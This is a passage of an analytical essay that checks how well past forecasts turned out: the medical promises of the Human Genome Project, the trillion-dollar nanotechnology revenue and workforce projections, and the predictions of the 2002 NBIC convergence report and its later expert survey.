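Newer figures are mixed. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the return on big companies' drug research rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. Scientists discovered the GLP-1 hormone in the 1980s, before the genome project began, so little of the gain from these drugs can be credited to the project. Returns also depend on expected sales, so a few very popular drugs can raise them even if companies develop no more drugs per dollar.

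Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026) reports that the number of new drugs entering development fell 32% in five years while research spending rose 45%. Each dollar therefore started about half as many projects. But companies also seem to be dropping weak drugs sooner, since 38% of disclosed failures now come in the first phase of human trials. If companies are choosing better, fewer starts could still lead to as many approvals, but it will take some years to find out.

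A count of approvals also gives every drug equal weight. Half of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had orphan status, which is for drugs that treat diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The number of approvals can therefore rise with only a small gain in public health.

### Two verdicts

In April 2010 Collins reprinted six predictions for that year and judged that all had come true, "with some caveats". He admitted that the consequences for patients had been modest and that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

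The six forecasts were a cautious selection. Harvard Magazine (2001) reported a bolder prediction from Collins's Harvard talk, that by 2010 we would understand the genetic basis of most diseases. Neither this nor the prediction about gene therapy was among the six. Tests for inherited risks of breast and colon cancer were already in use when Collins made the forecasts, so predicting a dozen tests by 2010 was modest. Another of the six was that many family doctors would "begin" to practise genetic medicine, which is hard to disprove. The six also included a forecast that access would remain unequal, which few people would have doubted.

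Joyner and Paneth, a physician and an epidemiologist, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019. They argued that none of the six medical benefits shown in a diagram from the 1999 lecture had arrived on the expected scale. They found "no impact" of the project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health.

Their article is a short opinion piece with no statistical test. Nobody knows what life expectancy would have been without the project. Life expectancy is also a blunt measure, because a drug can greatly help a small group of patients without noticeably changing national death rates. Crizotinib, a lung cancer drug that Collins praised in 2010, suits about 5% of lung cancer patients and shrinks tumours in about three-quarters of those, or fewer than one lung cancer patient in 25.

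Collins predicted an average life span of 90, but American life expectancy has risen by only about two years since 2000. The big gains in public health came from measures other than genomics. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, better diets, cheap drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, and improved treatment have helped cut the US death rate from coronary heart disease by more than 75% since 1968. Less smoking explains 40–50% of the fall in men's cancer deaths.

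Collins counted a prediction as true once a test or a law existed, while his critics Joyner and Paneth wanted to see longer lives across a whole population. The forecasts for 2020 fall between these standards because they said that matching treatment to genes would be normal practice. The fairest measure for them is the share of patients whose treatment changes because of a genetic result. That share is substantial in some cancers, small in most common diseases, and well short of what Collins forecast.

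Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the cancer forecasts look more accurate. At least eight of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 are for cancers with a particular genetic change, including three for lung cancer. Collins had this kind of treatment in mind, but progress falls short of the prediction by Collins and colleagues that doctors would fingerprint every tumour by 2020 and treat it accordingly. It is less clear whether patients live much longer as a result. Sturdy's 2025 review finds large gains for a few cancers, such as some blood cancers, but a limited effect on outcomes overall.

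Gene therapy has also advanced. In October 2026 Noah Fromson wrote in HealthLab that treatments that replace, silence or edit genes were already changing care, though only a fraction of the more than 6,000 rare genetic disorders had treatable targets. That month Roxanne Khamsi described in The Atlantic several recent cases that showed the risks of the treatments.

The expected date of the wider revolution has repeatedly moved later. In 2000 Collins expected a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps another 15 or 20 years. In 2010 he told HealthDay, a news service, that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years". The Japanese experts also kept pushing back their forecast date for a cure for spreading cancers.

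Forecasts like these also served as promises, which Sturdy distinguishes from predictions because promises help to attract money and coordinate people's work. Eric Green, Collins's successor at NHGRI, told GEN that bold goals had provided inspiration. A forecaster who is also raising support for a programme has some reason to choose an early date. *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) makes new forecasts, adding artificial intelligence and very large collections of patient data to the list of things expected to transform health care.

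## Nanotechnology forecasts of 1999 to 2001 and their results

In March 1999 Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), asked the White House to back a national research programme on nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000, with a first-year budget of $464 million. According to Roco's *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023), Congress passed a law in 2003 to support the programme for the long term, and by 2023 it had cost about $40 billion. The NNI defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a strand of DNA is about two nanometres wide.

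The White House sent Congress a report on the programme, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative: Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution* (2000). Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, forecast that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion of products a year "in 10-15 years from now", a figure that NSF had obtained from industry. He also forecast two million nanotechnology workers, assuming that each would produce $500,000 of goods a year.

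Both forecasts changed as people repeated them. People gave the date as 2015 and turned the products that nanotechnology would "affect" into a trillion-dollar "nanotechnology market". In a white paper quoted by the news site Nanowerk in *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, the consultancy Cientifica wrote that NSF expected more than 200 million workers, a hundred times the real forecast.

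### The official result

Roco reported in 2023 that the revenue forecast had come true by 2013. His figures cover products that need nanotechnology to be competitive. The last column of the table shows the forecast curve from *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020* (Roco 2012), which grows about 25% a year and reaches $1 trillion in 2015.

| Year | Reported revenue | Growth per year since the row above | Reported workers | Forecast curve |
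|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $30 billion | – | 60,000 | $35 billion |
| 2010 | $335 billion | 27% | 660,000 | $328 billion |
| 2013 | $1,190 billion | 53% | 2.38 million | $640 billion |
| 2020 | $3,000 billion | 14% | 6 million | $3,050 billion |

NSF announced in 2014 that the world had reached the target two years early, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. The 2001 wording allowed any year from 2011 to 2016, so by that standard the world reached the target on time.

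If the reported revenue is right, this forecast was good, and better than some later ones. Lux Research, the consultancy whose surveys underlie the 2010 and 2013 figures, predicted in 2004 that sales would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014. In 2008 it predicted $3.1 trillion for 2015, according to the American Ceramic Society, and a year later it cut this to $2.5 trillion because of the recession (*Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth*, 2009). If revenue grew steadily between Roco's figures for 2013 and 2020, the 2015 total would be only about $1.5 trillion.

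But Roco proposed the programme, promoted the forecast and then tallied the results in a journal that he edits (another editor handled the review). NSF and the NNI's coordinating office paid for part of Lux's 2014 survey. These connections are a good reason to look at how Roco and Lux arrived at their figures, though they don't make the figures wrong.

### What counts as nanotechnology revenue

Lux divides the field into three stages, described in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Nanomaterials are raw ingredients such as nanoparticles and nanotubes. Nanointermediates are parts with nanoscale features, such as coatings and memory chips. Nano-enabled products are finished goods that contain them, such as cars and computers. The trillion-dollar totals include the full price of the finished goods.

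Nanowerk's Michael Berger cites Cientifica's example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. The whole $100 is counted in the nanotechnology market total. Berger adds that if one component of the Chevrolet Impala contained nanoparticles, the full value of every Impala sold would be counted too.

Roco's estimates are top-down. Experts judge what share of an industry's output depends on nanotechnology, and he applies that share to the industry's total revenue. He argues that this is more reliable than adding up reports from individual factories, where staff find it hard to identify what nanotechnology contributed. That is a fair point, but it makes the estimates highly sensitive to how the experts interpret "depends on".

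The definition of nanotechnology makes a large difference for computer chips. Roco estimates that chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres brought in $90 billion of the chip industry's $150 billion in 2010, and about $350 billion of $410 billion in 2020. In 2000 the share was zero. But the NNI's definition also requires unique phenomena, and Roco separately estimates that chips with "nanoscale behavior" made up about 30% of revenue in 2010 and 70–80% in 2020. By his figures, half of the chip revenue that met the size limit in 2010 did not meet the other condition.

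Chipmakers had been shrinking their components for decades before the NNI existed. Lux therefore classed chips below 100 nanometres as "established" nanotechnology in 2004, along with some old types of alloy and catalyst. Established products made up $146 billion of that year's $158 billion in nanotechnology sales, and "emerging" nanotechnology made up less than $13 billion. Counting established products thus makes the total about twelve times larger. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the NNI could not verify the basis for Lux's estimates.

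Lux's figures also don't match the start of Roco's series. Roco puts revenue at $30 billion in 2000, but Lux's total for emerging nanotechnology passed $30 billion only in 2005, after more than doubling in a year, according to UPI's *Nano World* (2006). Sales are unlikely to have fallen by more than half and then recovered between 2000 and 2005, so the early and late rows of the table probably use different definitions.

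### Growth that speeds up and then slows down

Reported revenue grew by 53% a year from 2010 to 2013 and by 14% a year after that. It rose by $855 billion in those first three years, more than twice what the whole chip industry earned in 2020, so most of the increase must have come from finished goods.

Counting whole products can produce jumps like this. If a company sells $100 billion of phones a year and their main chip goes from 110 to 90 nanometres, "nanotechnology revenue" rises by $100 billion, even though the phones may hardly change. If many products cross the 100-nanometre threshold within a few years, the total rises sharply, then grows more slowly because few large products are left to cross it. Lux's earlier figures are just as uneven, with sales rising from about $30 billion in 2005 to about $146 billion in 2007, and then by only 32% a year to 2010.

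The surveyors may also have added new kinds of product to their list between 2010 and 2013, or the growth may have been real. In 2001 Roco expected adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and the table fits that too. The totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. That would require calculating the 2013 revenue of only the products on the 2010 list and seeing how much of the rise remains. Roco also does not explain why the 2014 announcement put US revenue in 2013 at $318 billion while his 2023 table puts it at $284 billion.

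The 2020 figure is even weaker evidence. Roco's slides from March 2012 already gave $3 trillion and six million workers for 2020, labelled "extrapolation". The 2023 table repeats both numbers but labels them "survey". If revenue had continued to grow at 25% a year from the 2013 figure, it would have reached about $5.7 trillion by 2020, so a measured total of $3 trillion would mean that growth slowed by just enough to match the old forecast almost exactly. That is possible, but the newest market survey among the table's cited sources dates from 2016, and the only later sources are a book chapter and a set of slides by Roco. Roco did revise the American figure, from a forecast of $1 trillion to $750 billion. Still, it seems best to treat the $3 trillion as at least partly the old forecast carried forward.

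Each workforce figure is revenue divided by about $500,000, as Roco acknowledges. For example, revenue of $1,190 billion gives 2.38 million workers. Once the revenue forecast came true, the workforce forecast was bound to as well, so the two should count as one success.

The method also assumes that a worker produced no more in 2020 than in 2000. If output per worker had risen by 2% a year, the same revenue in 2013 would imply about 1.8 million workers, and the forecast of two million would have narrowly failed.

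A direct count would be more useful. Lux attempted one for 2004 and found about 6,250 new jobs at start-ups and 3,000 at larger companies, mostly for researchers with doctorates. Manufacturing employment did not change, which suggested that factory workers were moving from ordinary products to nano-enabled ones. Roco's method counts these workers as nanotechnology workers, even though their jobs are not new.

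### Why forecasts differed a hundredfold

Other forecasters at the same time predicted a market of a few tens of billions of dollars. The market research company BCC Research valued the nanotechnology market at $11.6 billion in 2007 and expected it to reach $27 billion in 2013, according to PCI Magazine's *Study Forecasts High Growth for Global Nanotechnology Market* (2008). In a later edition, BCC Research expected $26 billion in 2015, according to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010), so even this cautious forecast slipped by two years.

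Most of the difference between the forecasts is in what they count:

| What the forecast counts | Forecaster | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nanomaterials | Lux | 2014 | $13 billion |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices | BCC Research | 2015 | $26 billion |
| Whole products, without chips | Cientifica | 2015 | $1,500 billion |
| Whole products, with chips | Cientifica | 2015 | $2,950 billion |

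The last figure is 113 times the second. Lux made its $13 billion and $2.6 trillion forecasts in the same report, though the larger is 200 times the smaller. Lux's research director, Matthew Nordan, explained in the trade magazine Assembly that the economic effect would come from how companies used the materials, not from sales of the materials.

The narrow count understates nanotechnology's economic effect, because the 10 cents of nanomaterial may be what makes the $100 drug work. Silicon sales would understate the importance of the microchip in the same way. The magazine IEEE Spectrum similarly objected to Nanowerk's enthusiasm for the $26 billion figure, arguing that sales of nanomaterials are only one measure among several. The wide count is too large because it includes the value of the car's engine, seats and tyres.

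A better measure would be the extra amount buyers pay for the nanotechnology. In 2005, products containing it cost on average 11% more than comparable products, according to UPI. On sales of $30 billion, that is about $3 billion of added value. If the same premium had applied in 2013, the $1,190 billion would shrink to about $118 billion. This estimate is rough, because the premium surely varied between products and competition may have passed some of the gains on to buyers as lower prices. Still, it suggests that the true contribution was well above the narrow counts and far below a trillion dollars.

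The 2001 forecast therefore probably came true in the loose sense that Roco used, because it counted any product that nanotechnology affected. Most business plans and funding applications described it instead as a forecast of a $1 trillion nanotechnology market, and no such market existed by 2015.

### Four generations of products

Roco also forecast what kinds of product would appear. He described four overlapping generations, each more complex than the last:

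| Generation | Examples | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures | Coatings, nanoparticles, nanostructured metals | 2001 |
| Active nanostructures | Transistors, targeted drugs, materials that adapt | About 2005 |
| Nanosystems | Three-dimensional networks, guided assembly, robotics | About 2010 |
| Molecular nanosystems | Molecular devices "by design" | About 2015, later 2015–2020 |

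According to the magazine Electronic Design, each generation in Roco's scheme began in the year of its first commercial prototypes. That is an easy test, since a prototype may never become a product. First-generation products were also already on sale when the scheme appeared in print, so only the later generations were forecasts.

The first two generations of nanotechnology arrived. Nanoscale coatings and catalysts are ordinary industrial goods, and by 2015 Intel was making processors with 14-nanometre transistors. Two of the Covid-19 vaccines carry their genetic instructions in tiny fatty capsules, and these are the closest match to the targeted drugs forecast for the second generation.

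The third is harder to judge. Roco's examples in 2012 included new "hierarchical architectures", structures built in levels from the nanoscale up to a size a person could hold. In 2023 he still described creating them as a primary research challenge.

The fourth generation has not arrived as a class of products. The examples Roco gave in 2012, including artificial cells and small machines that assemble themselves from DNA, were still in research. The fourth generation needs general methods for making nanoscale "materials and systems by design", which his 2023 review lists among the aims the programme had not fully achieved, because reliable tools for predicting how such designs would behave were not ready. The review sets the economical production of nanoscale components by design as a goal for the next 10 to 20 years, which moves the target date to between 2033 and 2043.

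On a lenient reading, the fourth-generation forecast could still count as correct, because laboratories had built DNA devices with moving arms before 2012, and these might be called prototypes. Roco's own evidence for the later generations is mostly about research. Research papers shifted to nanosystems after 2010 and to molecular nanosystems after 2015, in the order and at roughly the dates he had forecast. The scheme therefore predicted research topics much better than commercial products.

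Many people had expected more. By 2007 Cientifica was writing that many of the "revolutionary and disruptive" technologies had failed to emerge. Berger pointed out that the market forecasts had never covered these. The forecasts counted improvements to existing goods, while much of the excitement was about machines that would build things atom by atom. A reader who saw both in one article could easily think the trillion-dollar forecast was for the machines.

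### Absorbed or failed?

Few people now speak of a nanotechnology industry. Time (2015) reported that investors put more than $1 billion into the field in the early 2000s, when there were 1,200 start-ups. Ten years later, two of the best-known listed companies were trading at less than a tenth of their peak prices, and a fund that tracked nanotechnology shares had closed. Many surviving companies had dropped "nano" from their names or descriptions and called themselves materials, chip or drug companies.

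Roco replies that nanotechnology is a general-purpose field, like information technology. It brings together knowledge from many disciplines and spreads into many industries, which use it without calling it nanotechnology. Tim Harper, who founded Cientifica, gives much the same account from the business side in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* He now calls the trillion-dollar forecast "a trap", and argues that the investment bubble failed while other industries absorbed the useful parts of nanotechnology as tools, materials and standards.

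This is not an excuse made up afterwards. Nordan was already denying in 2004 that nanotechnology was an industry, and Roco includes a general-purpose technology among the aims he traces back to 1999. At a 2013 forum held by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, participants agreed that nanoscale manufacturing had features of a general-purpose technology.

A field that spreads into other industries can look like one that fizzles out, because both lose their name, their start-ups and their investors. Chips would have kept shrinking for some time in either case. Roco expects nanotechnology's spread through the economy to become the dominant stage only in the 2030s, which also delays the point at which anyone could show the forecast was wrong.

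Some evidence counts against calling the forecasts outright failures. The number of research papers on nanotechnology grew by about 13% a year from 2000 to 2020, compared with 3.3% for technology as a whole, and patent applications grew by 19% a year. These counts do not depend on the revenue estimates, but they do depend on the keywords that researchers search for. They show that the field produced a great deal of research, but not that its effect on industry grew.

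A useful test would compare each product with the best alternative that uses no nanotechnology, to see how much worse or more expensive the alternative is. An mRNA vaccine would hardly work without its capsules, which protect the mRNA and get it into cells. The main difference in a sunscreen without nanoparticles would be that it looks whiter on the skin. Adding up these differences would give a far smaller total than adding up prices, but it would measure what nanotechnology contributed.

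Another test would check whether inventions in chips, batteries and medicines draw more often on NNI-funded research than on other research of the same age. The National Research Council found in 2006 that the agencies were not collecting the data needed to link their nanotechnology spending to inventions, so testing the early years would now require reconstructing much of that data.

Comparing industries would also help. Roco estimates that by 2020 nanotechnology affected 80–90% of revenue in chips, about half in catalysts and drugs, and about 3% in wood processing. If nanotechnology is a general-purpose technology, chips should have improved faster because of it than wood processing did. But Roco also notes that the industries that adopted it most tend to be those that spend most on research, and these would probably have improved faster anyway. The comparison would therefore have to test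 whether each industry's rate of improvement changed after it adopted nanotechnology.

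## The NBIC report of 2002 and the argument over it

In May 2001, sixteen months after President Clinton announced the nanotechnology programme, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at NSF, began to organise a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (the study of how minds work). It took place at NSF on 3 and 4 December 2001, with the US Department of Commerce as co-sponsor. The fifty or so presentations came from scientists, managers at companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and politicians including Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House.

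*Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006), a critical article on the project, points to a precedent, a RAND report from earlier in 2001 that described how biotechnology, nanotechnology and new materials would combine with information technology by 2015. The workshop added cognitive science and the goal of making people more capable.

Roco and Bainbridge (2002), in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, drew the four fields as the corners of a tetrahedron, with each connected directly to the other three. They listed twenty benefits to expect within 10 to 20 years, between about 2012 and 2022, including fast connections between brains and machines, bodies that resist stress and ageing, lighter and better-informed equipment for soldiers, and new ways to run organisations. If many of these came together, they wrote, the century might end in "world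 peace, universal prosperity". They asked the government to make converging technologies for human performance a national research priority.

### The mechanism

The two editors based their argument that the fields would merge on what they called material unity at the nanoscale. They reasoned that because everything consists of atoms and molecules, the same methods should eventually work on both a silicon chip and a nerve cell. The premise is true, but it doesn't show how fast the fields would merge. Chemists and biologists had long known that crystals and cells contain the same kinds of atoms, yet their fields had not advanced at the same pace. The gun and sewing-machine industries were likewise linked by their shared toolmakers.

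So the argument depends on the tools. Roco and Bainbridge expected work at the borders between fields to produce "transforming tools", meaning instruments, methods of analysis and materials that several fields could use. This is the best-supported part of the mechanism, and the clearest list of examples comes from a critic. Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, a report for the European Commission, went through nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology and described what each offers the other two. The 2006 article adds two examples that involve the study of the brain. A tetrahedron has six edges, and help can run both ways along each, which makes twelve possible links:

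| Help from | To nanotechnology | To biotechnology | To information technology | To cognitive science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | – | Probes, sensors, imaging | Smaller chips | No example |
| Biotechnology | Ways to recognise cells and carry cargo to them | – | DNA computing (expected) | No example |
| Information technology | Precise control of patterning | Models of complex processes | – | Brain imaging |
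| Cognitive science | No example | No example | Artificial neural networks | – |

Eight of the twelve links have an example, though one of those examples, DNA computing, was only a hope. The four links without an example all involve cognitive science. An example shows that a link exists, but not how strong it is.

Roco and Bainbridge also relied on the mathematics of complex systems, which they thought would let researchers study cells, brains and whole societies as layered systems of the same general kind. This was mostly assertion, because a common mathematics speeds up a field only if it predicts better than the field's existing models, and nobody had shown that it did so in all four fields. The contributors also disagreed about whether to explain things by their parts. The editors started from the smallest parts of matter and built upwards, while the futurist James Canton welcomed convergence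 as an escape from the "tyranny of reductionism".

The boldest claim was that progress "can become self-catalyzing". A chemical reaction is self-catalysing if its own product speeds it up, so this is a strong claim of mutual acceleration. In the two-field model, it would require the two couplings to multiply to nearly 1. The editors did not estimate any coupling, and they made the claim conditional on the country pressing ahead hard, because barriers would harden if it hesitated.

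That condition makes the claim very hard to test, because pressing ahead means more research money, which can speed up a field without any coupling. If progress was then disappointing, a defender could say that the government had not pressed hard enough.

Some contributors seem to have had a much simpler process in mind. In one verse in the volume, cognitive scientists think of a thing, "Nano people" build it, "Bio people" implement it and "IT people" monitor and control it. Nothing in this sequence feeds back to the start to make the next round faster.

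### A forecast that was also a proposal

The editors worked for the agency that would have handed out much of the money, so, like Collins, they had a reason to promise large benefits soon. Early versions of the report argued for urgency more crudely, warning that "we may not have the luxury of delay" because the world had become unstable and might suffer an unpredictable catastrophe. The editors cut this warning from later versions.

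ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, says futuristic visions were used deliberately to promote technology in the United States at this time. It calls the method "hope and hype" and sees advantages in it, since visions attract young scientists and keep politicians and companies interested. The danger is that expectations rise too high.

### The critics

*Carried Away with Convergence*, published in the summer of 2003 by the editors of The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and ethics, was the first substantial attack on the report in the United States. It mocked the mood-sensitive cosmetics, the doctorate in mathematics "with 'one click'" and the plan to run human minds on computers. It also complained that the volume collected unrelated statements without sorting the plausible ideas from the fantastic ones. Its other serious complaint was that the contributors mentioned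 ethical problems and then moved on, apart from a few who considered what makes someone the same person after a move into hardware.

The first complaint matters more for scoring the forecasts. Because the report doesn't rank its ideas, a defender can cite the sober medical proposals and a critic can cite mind uploading. The New Atlantis editors ended by warning that the technologies would lead to disaster unless people weighed the consequences. They seem not to have noticed that this warning assumes the technologies would work.

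The European Commission responded with an expert group of 25 people, chaired by Kristine Bruland. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, its rapporteur, drafted the report, which the group delivered in July 2004. The group defined converging technologies as fields that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". It held that fields merge when somebody sets a goal that needs several of them, such as treating obesity or getting computers to process ordinary language, and not because of the structure of matter. Since different goals bring together different fields, the group saw choosing the goals as the first task, and it wanted social scientists and the public to take part.

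The group also challenged material unity directly. Engineering from the bottom up can solve only problems that have a physical basis, and problems about what a sentence means or how people treat one another may not have one. Nordmann gives the example of a device that lets patients monitor their own bodies. Some people are ill partly because they lack attention, and they might feel worse if a machine told them they were physically healthy.

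The group's position against human enhancement was harder to defend. It recommended engineering "for the mind and for the body" instead of engineering of them. Yet one of its examples of good research, a Swedish project to build an artificial hand, involved reading signals from microchips implanted in patients' nerves or brains. The group could reasonably answer that the hand restores an ability and does not add one, but then the useful distinction is between healing and enhancing, regardless of where the engineering happens.

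Its members also declared it certain that converging technologies would shape daily life in Europe, and their 16 recommendations included funding, new research centres and a permanent observatory. They agreed with the Americans that convergence was coming but disagreed about who should direct it.

The German parliament's technology assessment office doubted more of the premise. Coenen wrote its 266-page report, *Converging technologies and sciences* (2008), and published an English summary, *The debate about converging technologies* (Nanowerk, 2008). He found the new concepts of convergence too general to give researchers concrete questions or project goals. Scientists seldom used them in their papers, while ethics advisers and social scientists used them far more. The terms seemed to be spreading mainly because of political activity. He described the American approach and some others as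 often "superficial and rather rhetorical".

Nanowerk's summary also has evidence on the other side. Publications in areas where the four fields overlap had clearly increased over the previous ten years. Fields do keep merging, and they had been doing so without the label. Coenen considered it unsettled whether cognitive science could become an equal partner of the other three, and the gaps in the table above are also in cognitive science.

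### "If and then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) turns from the report to the debate around it. He describes arguments that begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand. One example is that if people could live indefinitely, then anyone who opposed the research would be complicit in their deaths. The reader starts worrying about the "then" without having examined the "if". Nordmann objects to both supporters and opponents of enhancement, because both accept the forecast in order to argue about it, as the New Atlantis editors had done.

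Nordmann's best example is a suggestion, in the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, that the devices might match natural speech by 2020. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, some four years later. The 2020 date assumed "a similar rate of progress". Nordmann replies that spelling by concentration and putting thoughts directly into words are different abilities, so there is no trend from one to the other.

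Even if there is a trend, two measurements are too few to show whether the speed multiplies or rises by a fixed amount each year, and neither pattern gives the date of 2020. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word, is about 6,000 bits a minute on the same conversion. If patients' speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would reach that rate in about 2013. If it kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, they would need more than 600 years.

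Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that attention to remote futures takes it away from technologies already in use. He contrasts these debates with the one on climate change, where people first made sure that the trend was real. But a sufficiently bad outcome can deserve preparation even when it is unlikely, which is why people insure their houses. His rule would also have excluded some useful concern. His examples of incredible futures included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people should consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. With 24 years still to go, AI systems match or beat skilled people at much technical work, and thinking early about the consequences would not have been a waste.

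In *Knots and Strands*, his other essay of 2007, he explains how the argument made the forecast more believable. He writes that advocates of nanotechnology invited philosophers and social scientists to study its effects on the principle that "if it has social impact, it must be real". Each conference on the ethics of brain implants made the implants seem closer, even when the speakers opposed them. He included himself among the people who had helped to sustain the label.

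### The authors' replies

Bainbridge (2007), in *Converging technologies and human destiny*, answered the Europeans in the same issue. He rejected their caution because he thought it rested on religious traditions that science was undermining. He argued that falling birth rates and the decline of religion had left the old ethics without a basis, and that a unified science could supply a new one. He ended by proposing that the new civilisation should spread to the stars. The paper did not address the doubts about the mechanism, such as how cognitive science would speed up nanotechnology.

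The other reply was that convergence was already happening. In the third volume from the conferences, Bainbridge and Roco wrote that the unification of the four fields was "rapidly taking place today". A summary of another volume, SERC's *Progress in convergence*, said the network around the idea had grown into a real scientific and engineering community. Two years later, Coenen took nearly the opposite view, writing that the initiative had attracted fewer well-known scientists than its organisers had apparently hoped, and that a growing share of its papers came from organised transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits. The summary and Coenen were both judging who took part, which doesn't measure how fast the fields advanced.

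### What became of the programme

The organisers held further conferences in Los Angeles in 2003, New York in 2004 and Hawaii in 2005, and asked participants to estimate when particular advances would happen. By 2005 the initiative was past its peak, which Coenen places in 2003 and 2004. Military research bodies had withdrawn, and the most active supporters had lost their influence through staff changes at NSF and the Department of Commerce. The administration also had to be wary of religious conservatives, who disliked talk of redesigning people.

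He judged in 2008 that the initiative had plainly missed its goal of official status like that of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Funding explicitly for convergence had been limited even in the best years, and by 2008 only a few NSF activities still received it. The European Union had become the main public funder of research under that name. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of an EU project on the subject, people came to see the 2004 group's approach as the official European one, although some Commission staff worked from quite different ideas.

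NSF returned to the word "convergence" in 2016, when it made "Growing Convergence Research" one of ten long-term priorities that it called Big Ideas. In 2019 it launched the Convergence Accelerator, which pays teams to turn research into practical use quickly. These programmes differ a great deal from the 2002 proposal. NSF's current definition of convergence research is closer to Nordmann's than to the NBIC tetrahedron. It covers work that starts from a specific and compelling problem and deeply integrates several disciplines. These can be any disciplines, and the aim is not to enhance human performance.

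The national priority that Roco and Bainbridge asked for therefore never received funding in the form they proposed. Their forecast was conditional on that priority, so it did not get a full trial. But the government did spend heavily on the individual fields, including nanotechnology, and only the deliberate effort to join them went unfunded. If material unity and shared tools were as powerful as the report claimed, much of the joining should have happened anyway.

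Roco now regards the idea as a success. In the encyclopedia entry *Convergence Research*, Roco (2024) calls convergence "a core strategy in our knowledge society" and describes the results of converging technologies as prevalent. The entry's keywords include neural networks, the basis of current AI, but lists of NBIC research areas already included artificial intelligence and neural networks by 2008. The larger change is that Roco now applies the principles of convergence to society and to natural systems, including living ones, and writes of a "universal evolution pattern" in which fields come together and then diverge again. If fields that merge and fields that separate both fit the pattern, it is hard to see what result could count against it.

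## How the dated NBIC predictions turned out

William Sims Bainbridge picked 76 of the applications that appeared most often in the NBIC project's books. In about 2005, he asked 26 of the contributors to predict when people would achieve each one and to rate its benefits from 0 to 10. He published the answers as an appendix to the project's third book, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006).

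The first twenty items are the benefits that Roco and Bainbridge expected in 2002 to arrive within 10 to 20 years. Their own contributors dated nine of them to 2025 or later, outside that window, including fast links between brains and machines (2030) and profitable use of the Moon, Mars or asteroids (2050).

### What the dates mean

Bainbridge reported the median answer for each item, so half the panel expected it by that year and half expected it later or never. As in the Japanese surveys, the median hides disagreement. A median of 2030 could come from 26 people who all said 2030, or from a panel whose answers ranged from 2010 to 2100. Every median is a multiple of five, so a miss of two or three years is not meaningful.

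If the panel judged well, about half of the items should have arrived by their median dates. The medians for 41 of the 76 items had passed by the end of 2025, so about 20 of those should have come true. Nobody can count how many did, because many items have no measurable outcome, such as the prediction for 2015 that new organisational structures would "vastly increase the effectiveness of administrators".

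The panel was small, and its members had written or spoken for a project that promoted convergence. Each also had to date items far outside their own field. They may have expected what they liked to come sooner, since they gave the eight items dated 2015 an average benefit rating of 7.9, against 5.6 for the three dated after 2050. Bainbridge wrote that "we could not expect them to predict accurately" and called the survey a convenient way to record professional judgement.

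### Nine predictions that were due by 2025

The table covers nine of the predictions that are easier to check. "On time" means that the main claim, read naturally and without phrases such as "every person", came true within five years of the median.

| Median | Prediction | State in late 2026 | Timing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People anywhere get the information they need at once | About three-quarters of the world is online | On time in rich countries | Smartphones and mobile networks |
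| 2015 | Wearable sensors and computers report on health and surroundings | Smartwatches and fitness bands are common | On time | Cheap parts from the phone industry |
| 2015 | Changes to soldiers' biochemistry give them more endurance | Little beyond caffeine and older stimulants | Late | None yet |
| 2020 | Teams cooperate across barriers of language and distance | Machine translation and video calls are routine | On time | Software that learns from translated text |
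| 2020 | Genetics uses methods from language processing | Routine | On time | More data and computing power |
| 2020 | Combat aircraft do everything themselves except decide to fire | Prototypes fly | Late | Better software |
| 2020 | Tiny sensors give "error-free" warning of chemical, biological and other attacks | No such system | Late | None yet |
| 2025 | Many people carry an AI adviser that understands their emotions | Chatbots on phones | On time | Models trained on general text |
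| 2025 | The human body is more durable and resists ageing | No general change | Late | None yet |

The prediction about soldiers is the clearest miss. Three years before the predicted date, the National Academies' *Human Performance Modification* (2012) still gave energy drinks, brain-training video games and special diets for athletes as examples of current practice. *Superhumans* (2020), from the American defence research organisation CNA, placed genetic engineering and the engineering of devices for the body at the threshold between correcting problems and enhancing people.

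The aircraft prediction came closer to being right. An unmanned US Navy jet landed itself on a carrier in 2013, and the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American prototype designed to fight alongside crewed jets, first flew in 2019. In 2023 software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot. Engineers have demonstrated most of the predicted abilities separately, but air forces did not have aircraft in regular service that combined them in 2020.

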